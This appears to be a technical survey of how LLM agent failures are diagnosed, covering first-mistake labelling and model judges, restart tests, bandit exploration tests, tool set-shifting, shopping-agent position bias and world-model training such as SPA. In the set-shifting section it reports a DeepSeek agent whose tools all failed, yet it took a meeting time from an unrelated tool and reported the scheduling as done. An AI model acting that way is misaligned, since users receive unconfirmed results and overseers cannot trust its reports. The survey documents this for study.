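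Humans had already labeled the decisive step in 88 of the runs, so Claude's placement of the error could be partly checked. Claude placed the origin of the error at the labeled step in 40 of these runs, at an earlier step in 37 and at a later step in 11. Some difference is expected, since an error can enter a plan well before the agent acts on it.

Zhao and colleagues support the general point more firmly, because people settled every label, although they started from a model's draft. In 57.9% of their failed runs, the decisive error was a misuse of information that was already available, most often an unchecked assumption. Another 32.8% came from a lack of knowledge or skill, and 9.4% from obstacles in the environment or other causes. An agent that misuses available information may need a check before it commits to a decision, while one that lacks knowledge may need training or better instructions.

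### Can a model find the first mistake?

People cannot read thousands of runs, so developers often ask another model to do it. Rahman and colleagues tested six models as judges: Gemini 3.1 Pro, Gemini 3 Flash, Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.5, DeepSeek V4 Pro and Qwen 3.5-397B. On failed software runs, Gemini 3.1 Pro did best, naming the annotated first mistake in 26.8% of cases, and Claude Opus 4.6 did worst, at 7.2%. On terminal runs, the judges' scores ranged from 22.7% to 32.3%. The judges often came close. GPT-5.5, for example, found the exact step in 21.9% of software runs and was within three steps in 48.7%.

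The judges were better at telling whether a run contained an error than at locating it, but they made different kinds of mistakes. On software runs, GPT-5.5 caught 82% of the failures, but about 39% of the runs it flagged had not failed. Claude Opus 4.6 missed about two thirds of the failures. Specialised training helps. Scout, a small model that Rahman and colleagues trained on their labels, located mistakes better than much larger general models.

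Newer models still have this problem. In *Executable Prefix Values for Locating Agent Failures*, Shen, Tang and colleagues (2026) gave four judges the TRAVERSE instructions and mixed ten successful runs in with the failed ones. GPT-6.1 Sol and GPT-6 Astra each reported a mistake in eight of the ten successful runs, while a human annotator reported a mistake in one. A successful run can contain a real mistake, but because the judges report mistakes so readily, their labels on failed runs are less informative. *VERSE* (2026), which re-executed recorded runs of coding agents, also concludes that reading a run reveals the kind of failure far more reliably than the step at which the run went wrong.

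High scores for such judges on other benchmarks may be misleading. In *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution*, Naagarajan and Streif (2026) showed that always naming the last step is right 67% to 96% of the time on the data they examined. In *Auditing Failure Attribution*, Xu and Gao (2026) demonstrated another weakness in benchmarks with artificially inserted errors. In one of them, the agent's written reasoning stopped right after the inserted error. Judges trained on those labels scored almost 100%, but lost 31 to 99 points when Xu and Gao added plausible reasoning to the later steps. TRAVERSE avoids both problems because its errors occurred naturally and its first mistakes are spread over many positions.

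### Checking a label by restarting the agent

All of these scores treat an annotator's label as the truth. Shen and colleagues tested the labels themselves. They restored the exact state after a given step of a failed run, let the agent continue many times, and counted how often it succeeded. If V is the chance of success from a given point with the remaining steps, then:

drop at step t = V(after step t − 1) − V(after step t)

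In a failed run, V (the agent's chance of success) starts at the agent's usual success rate for the task and ends at zero, so the drops add up to that rate. Suppose an agent normally solves a task 60% of the time. Its chance of success is 55% after step 8, falls to 10% after step 9 and later reaches zero. Step 9 then accounts for 45 of the 60 points, or 75% of the loss. Shen and colleagues call a failure a cliff if a single step accounts for at least half the loss, and erosion if not.

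Shen and colleagues restarted 47 failed runs of Qwen3.6-27B on software repair, an average of 331 times per run. The four judges produced 162 labels. At 107 of the labelled steps (66%), the agent's chance of success did not fall, and only seven labels named the step with the largest drop. The human annotator did somewhat better, with no drop at five of the ten labelled steps they tested.

The result for any single step is noisy. With 16 restarts on each side of a step, the standard error of the difference can reach about 18 points, so the test would often miss a real drop of 10 points. The count across all steps is more informative, and only four of the 95 distinct steps tested showed a drop of 20 points or more.

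Still, a step can be correctly labeled a mistake even if V does not fall there, because V depends on what this agent usually does. If an agent almost always misreads a certain file, its chance of success is already low before it opens the file, and misreading it barely lowers that chance. The step is still wrong on the evidence and worth correcting. V is the better guide to when to restart a run, but a label of the first mistake may be more useful for changing how the agent usually behaves.

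Another way to test a diagnosis is to correct the suspected action and see whether the agent now succeeds. In *ReplayRCA*, Canale and Soulis (2026) did this with 62 failed runs in the simulated back office of an online shop. Each of 13 models read a failed run and proposed one replacement action. The original agent then continued five times after the replacement and, for comparison, five times after repeating its original action. This control is necessary because agents succeeded in 27.7% of continuations from a randomly chosen step even with nothing changed.

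A diagnosis that is off by one step can make an agent less likely to succeed. In one run, the agent had sent a customer an incomplete email at step 43. Nine models each rewrote the email, and the agent then succeeded in four or five of five continuations, compared with one of five with the original. Gemini 3.8 Flash instead changed a refund at step 42, and the agent failed all five times, although it had succeeded in three of five with the refund unchanged.

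Over all 62 failures, the best model, Grok 4.7, raised the success rate by 51.3 points, and five of the runs could not be repaired by any model. Repairing a run is easier than finding its first mistake, because the models knew that the run had failed and any effective repair counted. Canale and Soulis argue that agreeing with other models on a step and repairing a run are different abilities. GPT-6 Astra chose the most popular step more often than any other model but came eighth in repairs. But the ranking is weak evidence, because none of the differences between models was statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons, and choosing the most popular step was associated with better repairs, with a gain of 48.1 points compared with 30.5 for other steps.

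A developer learns much less from restarting the whole task. *Repair or Resample?* (Luan, Yu and colleagues, 2026) studied 536 failures of multi-agent systems and found that an unchanged rerun reproduced the same failure only 68% of the time, so a different result after a fix may be due to chance. Up to three complete retries repaired at most 6.9% of the failures, while a single correction at a suspicious step repaired 20.15%. The gap may be smaller elsewhere, because the study used a setting that minimises random variation, which makes retries less likely to take a new course.

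### When there is no single step to find

In 588 of the failed runs that Rahman and colleagues studied (about 43%), the annotators found no first mistake. The figures for noticing and recovering from mistakes exclude these runs. The restarts are consistent with this, since 109 of the judges' 162 labels came from runs that failed by erosion. Judges often name a step even when there is no clear first mistake. GPT-6.1 Sol answered "no mistake" for only one of 47 failed runs, while the human annotator did so for seven of 30. When a run fails gradually, comparing it with a successful run of the same task is likely to be more useful than arguing over which step was the mistake.

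The share of failures with a turning point also depends on how a turning point is defined. Naagarajan and Streif searched 596 failed customer-service runs for an action that made the goal unreachable and found one in only 66 (11.1%). In most of the others, the agent stopped or handed the customer to a human while the task was still possible. Rahman and colleagues can count giving up too early as a mistake. Definitions also affect how many successful runs are found to contain errors. Zhao and colleagues found at least one error in 71% of successful terminal runs, while Rahman and colleagues, using stricter criteria, found a first mistake in 23%.

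Some failures originate outside the agents. Wang and colleagues searched the raw records of 58 runs of Magentic-One, a system in which one agent, the orchestrator, directs several others. In 26 of them (45%), the model provider's content filter crashed the orchestrator by rejecting one of its requests. In 25 of those runs, the harness then printed a "final answer" that no agent had written. Some of these runs might have failed anyway because of an earlier agent error, but the answer marked wrong came from the harness. The dataset's human annotators blamed the orchestrator for four of the 25 failures and other agents, mostly the web-browsing agent, for the other 21. A developer who relied on those labels would have tried to improve the agent's browsing, which would not have stopped the crashes.

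## Testing how the agent chooses between options

Reading a run can show where an agent went wrong, but often not why it chose as it did. An agent that keeps repeating a failed command may have misread the error message, may know of no alternative, or may simply tend to do what it has just done. To separate such explanations, researchers use a bandit test, which strips a task down to the choice itself. The agent repeatedly picks one of several options, such as colored buttons, without knowing how well each one pays. (The name comes from "one-armed bandit", slang for a slot machine.)

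The agent sees only the result of the option it picks. It therefore has to balance exploration, which means trying uncertain options in order to learn about them, against exploitation, which means using the option that looks best so far. Regret measures what its choices cost compared with always picking the best option:

regret = sum over all picks of (average payoff of the best option − average payoff of the option picked)

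### Habit, greed and the UCB rule

Suppose an agent has made ten picks, each of which either won or lost.

| Option | Wins | Picks | Average | UCB value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2 | 6 | 0.33 | 1.21 |
| B | 2 | 3 | 0.67 | 1.91 |
| C | 0 | 1 | 0 | 2.15 |

An agent that repeats its most frequent action picks A. A greedy agent picks B, which has the best average so far. The UCB rule (short for upper confidence bound) picks C, because it adds a bonus for uncertainty:

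UCB value = average payoff + √(2 ln t ÷ n)

Here t is the total number of picks so far, and n is the number of picks of that option. For C, the value is 0 + √(2 × 2.303 ÷ 1) ≈ 2.15.

C has lost its only pick, which is weak evidence against it, since even an option that wins 70% of the time loses its first pick in 30% of runs. The greedy agent will never pick C again, because C's average is zero and A and B have already won, so their averages will always be higher. The UCB rule picks C next. If C loses again, its UCB value drops to 1.55 and the rule picks B.

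If the true chances of winning are 30% for A, 50% for B and 70% for C, the ten picks have a regret of 6 × 0.4 + 3 × 0.2 = 3. Settling on B would add 0.2 with every further pick. But exploration is worthwhile only if enough picks remain, so with one pick left, B is the sensible choice.

### The first tests, in 2024

*Can Large Language Models Explore In-Context?* (Krishnamurthy, Harris and colleagues, 2024) tested GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Llama 2 on bandits of this kind. In the harder version, the best of five buttons won 60% of the time and the others 40%. With a basic prompt, GPT-4 played 20 runs of 500 picks each. In more than 60% of the runs, it picked the best button only a handful of times and then never again. Never picking the best button wins about 200 times in a run, while always picking it wins about 300. Other combinations of model and prompt kept picking all the buttons about equally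 often.

Krishnamurthy and colleagues built 32 prompt designs by combining five changes to the basic prompt. Only GPT-4 explored well, and only with a prompt that combined a hint about the need to explore, a request to reason step by step, and a summary of how often it had picked each button and each button's average reward. Without the summary, the same prompt failed. The researchers point out that such a summary is hard to write when there are many options or when the best option depends on the situation.

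### Greediness, frequency bias and the knowing-doing gap

In *LLMs are Greedy Agents*, Schmied, Bornschein and colleagues (2025) studied why such failures happen. They tested the 2, 9 and 27 billion parameter versions of Gemma 2, a family of open Google models, and measured three faults separately.

| Fault | Measure | 2B | 9B | 27B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Greediness | Share of ten buttons tried at least once in 50 picks | 40% | 65% | 65% |
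| Frequency bias | Share of choices that repeat the most frequent action although a better one is in the history | 96% | Not reported | 14% |
| Knowing-doing gap | Correct calculation of the best button, against picking it | Not measured | Not measured | 87% against 21% |

Each model was run on 64 bandits to measure greediness. The models mostly stopped trying new buttons after about ten picks, which would have been enough to try every button once, and left several untried. When they had to answer without writing any reasoning, they tried only about a quarter of the buttons. With 20 buttons, even the largest models tried 45%.

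These figures depend partly on the labels. When the options were labeled with numbers instead of colors, the 27B model tried almost 90% of the options when there were ten and 60% when there were twenty.

An agent can sometimes do well while leaving options untried. In the main version, the buttons' average payoffs lay between 0 and 1, but single payoffs varied around them with a standard deviation of 1, so one pick revealed little about a button's average. With 20 buttons, the 9B and 27B models had less regret than the UCB rule after 50 picks. Schmied and colleagues attribute this to the short test, in which UCB uses many of its picks to try every button. Agents often work under step limits too, so a developer should judge a greedy agent by its regret over a realistic number of steps, as well as by the number of options it tries.

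To test for frequency bias, Schmied and colleagues wrote the history themselves, taking a few random picks and repeating the last one up to 100 times. They then calculated how likely the model was to choose each button next. The more often a button appeared in the history, the more likely the 2B model was to choose it, even when another button had earned higher rewards. The 27B model mostly avoided this bias but chose greedily instead. Schmied and colleagues suspect that the bias comes from training on text, which teaches a model to continue patterns. If so, each repeated command in an agent's history makes another repetition more likely, which could help explain the loops of failed commands in the kitchen run and in TRAVERSE.

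The knowing-doing gap is the difference between working out the right action and taking it. The researchers told the 27B model to write down the UCB rule, calculate each button's value and act on the result. They counted the calculation as correct if the button with the highest value was the right one, even if the numbers were slightly off. By that standard, 87% of the calculations were correct. But the model picked the right button only 21% of the time, and in 58% of cases it picked the best of the buttons it had already tried. (Elsewhere the paper gives 89% for correct calculations and 64% for greedy picks.)

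The paper includes one such response. The model had tried two buttons, blue and green. It gave the untried buttons a value of infinity, as the UCB rule requires, and wrote that it would explore them later. It then wrote that green had the highest value and picked green. Its conclusion contradicted the values it had just assigned, but its action matched the conclusion, so a developer who compares only the agent's stated decision with its action would miss this kind of error.

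The gap is also largely greediness again, though the scoring makes it look like a separate fault. A pick counts as greedy only if it has the highest value among the buttons already tried but not among all of them, which can happen only while some button is untried. In those cases the "correct calculation" is noticing that a button is untried, which is much easier than comparing close values. The test shows that the model neglected untried buttons even when explicitly told to try them, but it is weaker evidence of whether the model can act on a difficult calculation.

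### What training and forced exploration changed

Schmied and colleagues then trained the 2B and 9B models by reinforcement learning on their own reasoning and actions. The reward was the button's payoff, with a penalty of 5 for an answer with no valid action. Regret fell for both models. The share of the ten buttons that the 2B model tried rose by 12 percentage points, after falling at first. Frequency bias also weakened. When the history contained up to ten repetitions, the share of the 2B model's choices that were repeats fell from 70% to 35%, but that share stayed high after many repetitions.

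Rewarding exploration directly, with an extra point for each button the agent tried for the first time in a run, helped more and raised the share of buttons tried from 50% to 70%. Allowing more written reasoning also helped. Doubling the limit to 512 tokens (word fragments) brought the trained 2B model to the level of the trained 9B model. Without written reasoning, the trained 2B model barely matched the untrained 2B model that used it.

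According to the paper's summary, training also narrows the knowing-doing gap. The evidence is indirect, because the researchers measured the gap only in the 27B model and trained only the two smaller ones.

The most effective change, which required no training, was to make the agent try every button once at the start. The 27B model then came close to the UCB rule. This suggests that the model could use information about the options well enough but did not gather it on its own. A harness can force exploration this way if the options are few, listed and harmless. It would be a bad idea in a terminal, where the possible commands are endless and some delete files.

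Training on ordinary tasks can instead make agents explore less. *Look Before You Leap* (2026) had agents explore ALFWorld, SciWorld and TextCraft without a task and counted how many important places, objects and states they found. Qwen3-4B found 28.5% of them on average before GRPO training on tasks and 18.8% after. The two kinds of training probably differ because exploring a bandit earns more reward within the same run, whereas task training favors the shortest route to a goal. A falling pass@k during training can also be a sign that the agent is exploring less.

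### Exploration in larger tasks

In a bandit task, the agent can see every option, and choosing one does not change the others. *ODYSSEYARENA* (Xu, Yan and colleagues, 2026) tested agents in environments where actions have lasting effects and the rules are hidden. In one, the agent has 200 steps to turn on a set of lights, but a single switch can affect several of them. Gemini 3 Pro Preview, the best of more than 15 models, succeeded in 44% of runs, compared with 82% for people. It did slightly better than people in a power-grid task (30% against 25%), though people were far more likely to succeed at least once in four attempts.

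The researchers read 47 of Gemini's failed runs and labeled the problems in each, allowing more than one label per run. They found weak exploration in 38 runs, where the agent typically settled on a poor strategy without testing alternatives. In 27 runs, the agent gathered useful evidence but did not use it later, and in 13 it kept repeating invalid actions. Only two runs showed poor planning.

When the researchers supplied the hidden rules of the lights, the leading models solved nearly every task, so the difficulty was in finding the rules, not applying them. But this result doesn't show whether the agents tried too little or tried enough and drew the wrong conclusion. The harness may also have contributed to the failures. It kept the agent's past actions and their results but removed its earlier reasoning, so the agent had to reconstruct its hypotheses at every step.

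*Exploration and Exploitation Errors Are Measurable for Language Model Agents* (Park, Kim and colleagues, 2026) presents a way to score exploration without hand-labelling runs or reading the agent's reasoning. The agent moves around a grid and discovers what each square contains only by stepping on it. Some squares hold tasks, which the agent can complete only after completing certain other tasks. The tasks have meaningless names such as "YK2A", so general knowledge doesn't help.

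At each step, the scoring program works out which destinations would be useful:

- If no known task is ready to complete, only unexplored squares are useful, and a wasted move is an exploration error.
- If the final task is ready, or a task is ready and nothing is left to explore, a wasted move is an exploitation error.
- If there are both ready tasks and unexplored squares, a wasted move counts as both.

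A move is wasted if it takes the agent no closer to any useful destination. When there are several destinations, an agent could wander between them forever while always getting closer to one. The program therefore also counts moves that revisit places without making progress, such as closing a loop or entering the same square a third time. It doesn't compare the agent with one ideal route, so agents with different sensible strategies can all score well.

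Across 13 models, those with fewer exploration errors succeeded far more often (R² = 0.95 on a logarithmic scale; an R² of 1 is a perfect fit). Exploitation errors had almost no relation to success (R² = 0.006). The test's design partly explains these results, because an agent cannot complete tasks it has not found, and an agent that finds little has few chances to make exploitation errors.

The effects of changing the prompt are better evidence that exploration matters. GPT-4.1 succeeded in 63% of runs with the basic prompt, 80% with an added sentence telling it to prioritise exploration and 50% with one telling it to prioritise exploitation. A harness that listed the explored squares, the unexplored squares and the state of each task raised its success rate to 93%. This resembles the 2024 result, in which GPT-4 succeeded only when given a summary of the history.

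GPT-4.1's success rate also rose from 15% to 45% when the task used cooking steps instead of meaningless names. Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite's rate stayed at 25%, and it made more exploration errors. Familiar words can thus guide an agent's search or end it too early, so a developer cannot assume that the same labels will help every model.

### When a reliable option stops working

A tool that an agent has learned to rely on can stop working, and the agent then has to notice and switch to another. Psychologists call this ability set-shifting and test it in people with a card game whose sorting rule changes without warning. *Set-shifting Behavioral Test for Harnessed Agents* (Ye, 2026) adapts this idea to tools.

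The agent schedules meetings over 90 turns and has three equivalent groups of tools for finding a free time, but only one group works at any moment. The working group can change after turns 15, 40 and 65, and the only sign is that the old tools start returning failures. Ye ran each model 16 times and saved its state before the later changes, to continue the same history with and without a change. The table shows the percentage of turns the agent completed correctly after turn 40.

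| Model | No change | Back to a group that worked earlier | New group that had never worked |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 98 | 100 | 87 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 94 | 75 | 66 |
| MiMo-V2.5 | 100 | 99 | 60 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 80 | 74 | 39 |

In a smaller test of six runs, Claude Opus 4.8 completed 99% of turns after a switch to the new group.

One DeepSeek run shows how such a failure can go unnoticed. The agent chose the first group of tools at the start and kept using it through two changes. At turn 41 it tried two tools from that group and wrote "All failed." It then took a meeting time from a tool that only compares time zones, drafted the email and reported that it was done. It did the same in every turn up to turn 65. Each time, the user would have received a plausible email, although no tool had confirmed that the participants were free.

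Ye repeated one sequence of changes with clearer error messages that described the tool as temporarily unavailable. Neither GPT-5.5 nor DeepSeek adapted better, though this check had only four or five runs per model.

Ye's main score can be low even when an agent completes every task. It multiplies together the shares of tool calls that went to the group of tools that worked after each change. An agent that always calls one useless tool along with the right one has a share of 0.5 each time, so after three changes it scores 0.5³ = 0.125. GPT-5.5 averaged only 0.14 because it kept calling several groups at once, which is wasteful but protects it when one of them fails.

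An added instruction told the agents to keep using the tool that had last succeeded and to switch groups as soon as it failed. GPT-5.5's score rose from 0.14 to 0.86 and DeepSeek's from 0.38 to 0.74, while MiMo (0.13 to 0.15) and Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite (0.25 to 0.32) barely improved. This strategy is ideal for the test because a failure there always means that the whole group has stopped working. Since the instruction supplies the strategy, the gains show that the stronger models can follow it, but not that they would find it themselves. The instruction would be poor advice for tools that fail at random, where one failure is no reason to leave the best option.

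### Order, labels and framing

An agent's choice can also depend on how the options are described. Ye described the same groups of tools either as rival providers, any of which could do the job, or as parts of one service. In a cloud-storage task with five groups, GPT-5.5 called all five on every turn when they were described as parts of one service, and about one when described as rivals. The effect is large, but calling all five was hardly irrational, because the single-service description indicated that every part was needed. The agent relied on a misleading description, which a developer would fix by correcting the text.

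Shopping experiments show bias more clearly. In *What Is Your AI Agent Buying?*, Allouah, Besbes and colleagues (2025) showed agents a page with eight products in two rows of four and asked them to buy a good one for a typical person. They shuffled the positions and randomly varied prices, ratings, numbers of reviews and badges. From about 4,000 pages per model, they estimated how much each feature affected the choice.

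If all eight products were identical, an unbiased agent would pick each position 12.5% of the time. The published estimates imply the following shares instead.

| Model | Favorite position | Share | Least favored position | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | Top row, first column | 37% | Bottom row, third column | 4% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | Top row, second column | 27% | Bottom row, first column | 3% |
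| Gemini 2.5 Flash | Top row, third column | 20% | Bottom row, second column | 6% |

Preferring the top row may usually work, since real shops tend to put popular products there. The preference is harmless when the products are identical, but for Claude Sonnet 4 and GPT-4.1, a place in the top row offset roughly a doubling of the price. A randomly assigned "Overall Pick" badge raised a product's chance of selection from 10% to between 20% and 43%, depending on the model.

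The agents also missed small differences in tests that, unlike the others, had one right answer. When one of several otherwise identical products had a rating 0.1 higher, Claude Sonnet 4 chose a different one 29% of the time and GPT-4.1 about 15%.

Telling the agents to ignore position did not remove the effect. The effect also persisted when a plain list of product data replaced the web page, so the cause is not just how the models read a page. Allouah and colleagues conclude that the fix has to come from the system's design. The harness could, for example, present the choices in several random orders and take the most frequent answer, although this multiplies the number of model calls.

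*A Framework for Studying AI Agent Behavior* (Cherep, Ma and colleagues, 2025) compared how agents and people choose between similar products. The researchers showed 17 models, including GPT-5, pairs of products in two browser tabs and sometimes added a line such as "This product is a best seller!" The order of the products changed people's choices by 4 percentage points, and the added lines changed them by 9.9 points. The agents often responded three to ten times as strongly as people to order, price, ratings and added lines taken together, and the largest effects were above 90 points.

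A strong response is not always a bias, however. An agent that always buys the higher-rated product when it has no other information is behaving sensibly, even if people are less consistent. The order of two tabs carries no information about the products, so it is the better test of bias.

### Do these biases persist in current models?

At least some recent agents still commit early to one option. In *Do Multi-Agent LLMs Explore Each Other?* (2026), an agent chose 50 times between two other agents to handle a job, one of which was better. Over 30 runs, all the models tended to pick the same partner almost every time, and in many runs it was the worse one. The UCB rule mostly settled on the better partner. *Failing to Explore* (2026) found that simple explore-then-exploit rules beat the models on every task tested, but its detailed example of early commitment comes from Qwen2.5-7B, a small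 model from 2024.

The strongest models explore much better when the task is mainly a search. Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro succeeded in every run on the grid that Park and colleagues designed. In *MNIST-PRO* (2026), agents search an image but can see only part of it at a time. Claude 5 Fable searched thoroughly and seldom revisited places. But not every recent model explores well. In the harder version, GPT-5.6 Terra spent 46% of its moves on places it had already visited, even with a map.

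Larger models also get stuck repeating themselves, as Gemini 3 Pro Preview did in 13 runs. The direct measurement of the knowing-doing gap comes from a single 27-billion-parameter model. Ye's added instruction provides a rough indirect measure, since it specified exactly what agents should do. GPT-5.5 mostly followed it, while MiMo and Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite mostly did not, which suggests that the gap shrinks in stronger models.

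The evidence on order and badges is older, as both shopping studies used models from 2025 or earlier. In the study by Allouah and colleagues, newer models made fewer errors such as missing a cheaper product, but their position bias did not shrink in the same way. When Google replaced the preview version of Gemini 2.5 Flash with the official release, the model's preference moved from the bottom row to the top. A developer who had arranged the options to offset the preview version's preference would have made the problem worse, so it is worth shuffling the options and repeating the test after every model update.

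## Testing whether the agent understands an unfamiliar environment

In a bandit test, the agent knows how to press each button and only has to learn how much reward each one gives. In an unfamiliar environment, it may not know which actions exist or what they do. *Test-Time Adaptation for LLM Agents via Environment Interaction* (Chen, Liu and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a travel website that the agent has never seen. The agent tries to click "Search", but the button on this site is labeled "Go", so the action fails. The agent has misunderstood the site's format, meaning what observations look like and which actions are valid. An agent that clicks "Go" may expect a list of flights, but the site opens a window for confirming the date. That agent has misunderstood the site's rules, meaning what an action does.

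An agent can get the same error message whether it phrased a command wrongly or misunderstood the environment. ALFWorld returns "Nothing happens" after a command it cannot parse, but also after a well-formed command in the wrong place, such as cleaning a knife without first going to the sink. Clearer text or a list of valid commands may fix the first problem. To fix the second, the agent has to learn how the environment works.

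### A test for format and a test for rules

Testers can check whether format affects an agent's performance by presenting the same situation in different ways in the prompt. An agent that understands a maze should do equally well whether it sees a drawing or a list of connections. *Do LLMs Build Spatial World Models?* (2026) tests this with maze tasks and reports that success depends heavily on the notation.

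Another way to test for format errors is to give the agent a list of the valid actions at each step. *Does Learning to Predict the World Help Agents Act?* (Che, Yan and colleagues, 2026) tested Qwen2.5-7B in ALFWorld with and without such a list. With the list, the model succeeded in 11.5% of runs. When the prompt only described the format of an action, it succeeded in 0.02%, and 98% of its steps led to no action. Much of this model's trouble in ALFWorld is therefore producing a valid command. But the list also narrows the model's choices, so format doesn't account for all of the difference.

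A tester can check whether an agent knows an environment's rules by showing it a state and an action, asking what will happen, and comparing its answer with what the environment returns. The examples must be new to the agent. *Reinforcement World Model Learning for LLM-based Agents* (2026) measures accuracy on 512 unseen examples per benchmark, before and after training. The test can also be used outside games, as in *Qwen-AgentWorld* (2026), which sets the same prediction task in seven domains, including websites, search and operating systems.

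Many actions change very little, so a model that always answers "nothing changes" can look competent. It helps to have a separate score for actions that do change something. According to the survey *Bridging the Agent-World Gap* (2026), even strong models did only moderately well on such cases in a 2024 test based on text games. They had particular difficulty with arithmetic and with changes the environment makes by itself.

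### Perplexity

With an open model, a developer can also measure how unfamiliar a state looks before the agent has taken a single action. Perplexity measures how poorly a model predicts a text, token by token:

perplexity = exp(−average of ln p)

Here p is the probability the model gave to each token that actually came next. If the model gave each of these tokens a probability of 1/7, the perplexity would be 7, the same as for random guessing among seven equally likely symbols.

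Chen, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *Why Do LLM Agents Fail in Exploring New Environments?*, measured the perplexity of game states for Qwen2.5-1.5B, a small open model.

| Environment | Possible symbols per square | Perplexity of the raw state | With coordinates or positions added |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sokoban | 7 | 163.9 | 19.6 |
| FrozenLake | 6 | 187.1 | 15.4 |
| Sudoku (4 × 4) | 5 | 15.5 | 7.3 |
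| ALFWorld | Ordinary text | 6.0 | Not applicable |
| WebShop | Ordinary text | 11.7 | Not applicable |

A Sokoban state is a grid of characters such as "#" for a wall and "X" for a box. The model predicts these characters far worse than random guessing among the seven symbols would, because it gives most of the probability to text that never appears on a board. The added coordinates are written as a sentence such as "Player (P) is at (4,3); box (X) is at (3,3)".

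Perplexity could fall from 163.9 to 19.6 without the model reading the grid any better, because it is averaged over the whole text and the added sentence is easy to predict. If that sentence made up half of the tokens and had a perplexity of 2.3, the overall figure would fall to about 19.6 even if the grid's own perplexity stayed at 163.9. The comparison with random guessing is also rough, since one token can cover several squares. Chen, Zhu and colleagues treat perplexity as a sign of how familiar the notation is, not as a measure of the environment's difficulty.

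The coordinates' effect on training is better evidence that they help, because it depends on the coordinates being correct. When the researchers kept the sentence but filled in random coordinates, the agent's success rate stayed low throughout training.

### Exploration collapse

Chen, Zhu and colleagues used reinforcement learning to train four small models in these environments. Both pass@1 and pass@8 rose in ALFWorld and WebShop. In the unfamiliar games, pass@1 usually rose while pass@8 fell, a pattern the researchers call exploration collapse. The table shows both measures, in percent, before and after training on the raw states.

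| Model | Sokoban pass@1 | Sokoban pass@8 | FrozenLake pass@1 | FrozenLake pass@8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 5.5 → 16.9 | 25.8 → 35.9 | 8.1 → 22.8 | 32.8 → 30.1 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 8.3 → 21.2 | 33.2 → 39.8 | 10.2 → 10.8 | 41.0 → 24.6 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 16.3 → 25.6 | 47.3 → 34.0 | 17.2 → 22.1 | 49.2 → 30.7 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 12.5 → 31.4 | 35.9 → 35.5 | 6.9 → 7.6 | 26.9 → 16.0 |

Pass@1 can rise while pass@8 falls, because pass@8 partly depends on how much an agent's attempts vary. An agent that solves each board on a quarter of its attempts has a pass@1 of 25% and a pass@8 of 90%. If training makes it always solve three boards in ten and never solve the others, pass@1 rises to 30% and pass@8 falls to 30%. The agent can then no longer learn to solve the other boards from its occasional successes on them.

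The collapse is clear on FrozenLake, where pass@8 fell for all four models. On Sokoban, pass@8 rose for two models and barely changed for a third. In the Sokoban training that the researchers followed most closely, pass@k rose for the first 400 steps, then fell between steps 400 and 1,000. A developer who records pass@k during training can go back to a version of the model saved before the decline.

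Reinforcement learning does not always narrow the range of problems an agent can solve. In *Does RL Expand the Capability Boundary of LLM Agents?*, Zhai, Shao and colleagues (2026) used reinforcement learning to train Qwen2.5-7B to answer questions with a search tool. On 100 questions where the second search depends on the result of the first, the untrained model solved 77 at least once in 64 attempts, and the trained model solved 81. The trained model solved five questions that the untrained model never did and failed one that the untrained model had solved, a difference that could easily be chance. Still, there was no sign of narrowing. This fits the idea that narrowing is a problem in unfamiliar environments, since language models are already familiar with searching and reading ordinary text.

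### SPA

Chen, Zhu and colleagues argue that exploration collapses because the agent does not understand the states and how actions change them. Their remedy, SPA (Self-Experience Agent), teaches it this before rewarding it for success:

1. Add the coordinates of the important objects to every state.
2. Let the model play. At each turn it describes the current state, writes a plan, predicts the state that will follow and gives its actions.
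3. Replace its descriptions and predictions with the true states from the simulator. Leave its plans and actions as they are.
4. Fine-tune the model on these corrected runs.
5. Train it by reinforcement learning, with success in the game as the reward.

In one Sokoban example, the player is at (2,2), the box at (3,2) and the target at (4,3), in (row, column) coordinates. The actions are down, left, down. The first pushes the box to (4,2), and the other two move the player to the left of the box. The correct prediction is a board with the player at (4,1), the box at (4,2) and the target at (4,3), ready for a push to the right. An agent that predicts as if it could pull boxes, or that loses track of its own position, will produce a different board, and the corrected text shows it the actual result.

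The results for Qwen2.5-1.5B, in percent, show what each part contributes.

| Version | Sokoban pass@1 | Sokoban pass@8 | FrozenLake pass@1 | FrozenLake pass@8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 16.3 | 47.3 | 17.2 | 49.2 |
| Reinforcement learning only | 25.6 | 34.0 | 22.1 | 30.7 |
| Reinforcement learning with coordinates | 52.7 | 53.9 | 27.6 | 34.8 |
| SPA after step 4 | 8.3 | 36.7 | 9.8 | 43.8 |
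| SPA after step 5 | 59.8 | 69.5 | 70.9 | 75.0 |

The paper's main results are the rises from 25.6% to 59.8% on Sokoban and from 22.1% to 70.9% on FrozenLake, compared with reinforcement learning alone. On Sokoban, 27 of the 34 points came from adding coordinates, which is a change of format, so the agent's main difficulty was reading the game. On FrozenLake, coordinates added only 5.5 of the 49 points and the rest came with the training on predictions, so the main difficulty there was predicting what would happen.

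Step 4 on its own made the agent worse, so a developer who tested it at that point might have abandoned the method. The correct states were essential. When the researchers trained the Sokoban agent on its own uncorrected descriptions and predictions, the final pass@1 was 39.2%, lower than with coordinates alone. When they collected the runs with random moves, it was even lower, at 20.2%.

The trained agent's success rate kept rising even though its predictions were right only 31.9% of the time after step 4 and 46.6% in the middle of step 5. Chen, Zhu and colleagues therefore describe what it learned as a better starting point for reinforcement learning, not a model of the game that it could use to plan.

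The most important limit is that the trained models were small, with between 0.5 and 3 billion parameters. Without further training, GPT-OSS-20B, an open model with 20 billion parameters, solved 45.8% of the Sokoban boards and 68.8% of the FrozenLake boards. Given eight attempts at each board, it solved 84.4% and 100% at least once. A model of that size has much less to gain from training, and the researchers did not train one. The main tests also used small puzzles, with a single training run for each result. The only test outside these puzzles was in ALFWorld, where SPA raised the pass@1 of the 0.5-billion-parameter model from 30.4% to 52.1%.

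SPA also needs a simulator that reveals the true state, and a live website does not reveal this. The agent's learning was specific to the game it trained on. After training on Sokoban, it solved 15.9% of FrozenLake boards, compared with 17.2% for the untrained model. It solved 0.9% of larger Sokoban boards with two boxes.

### Whether better prediction causes better action

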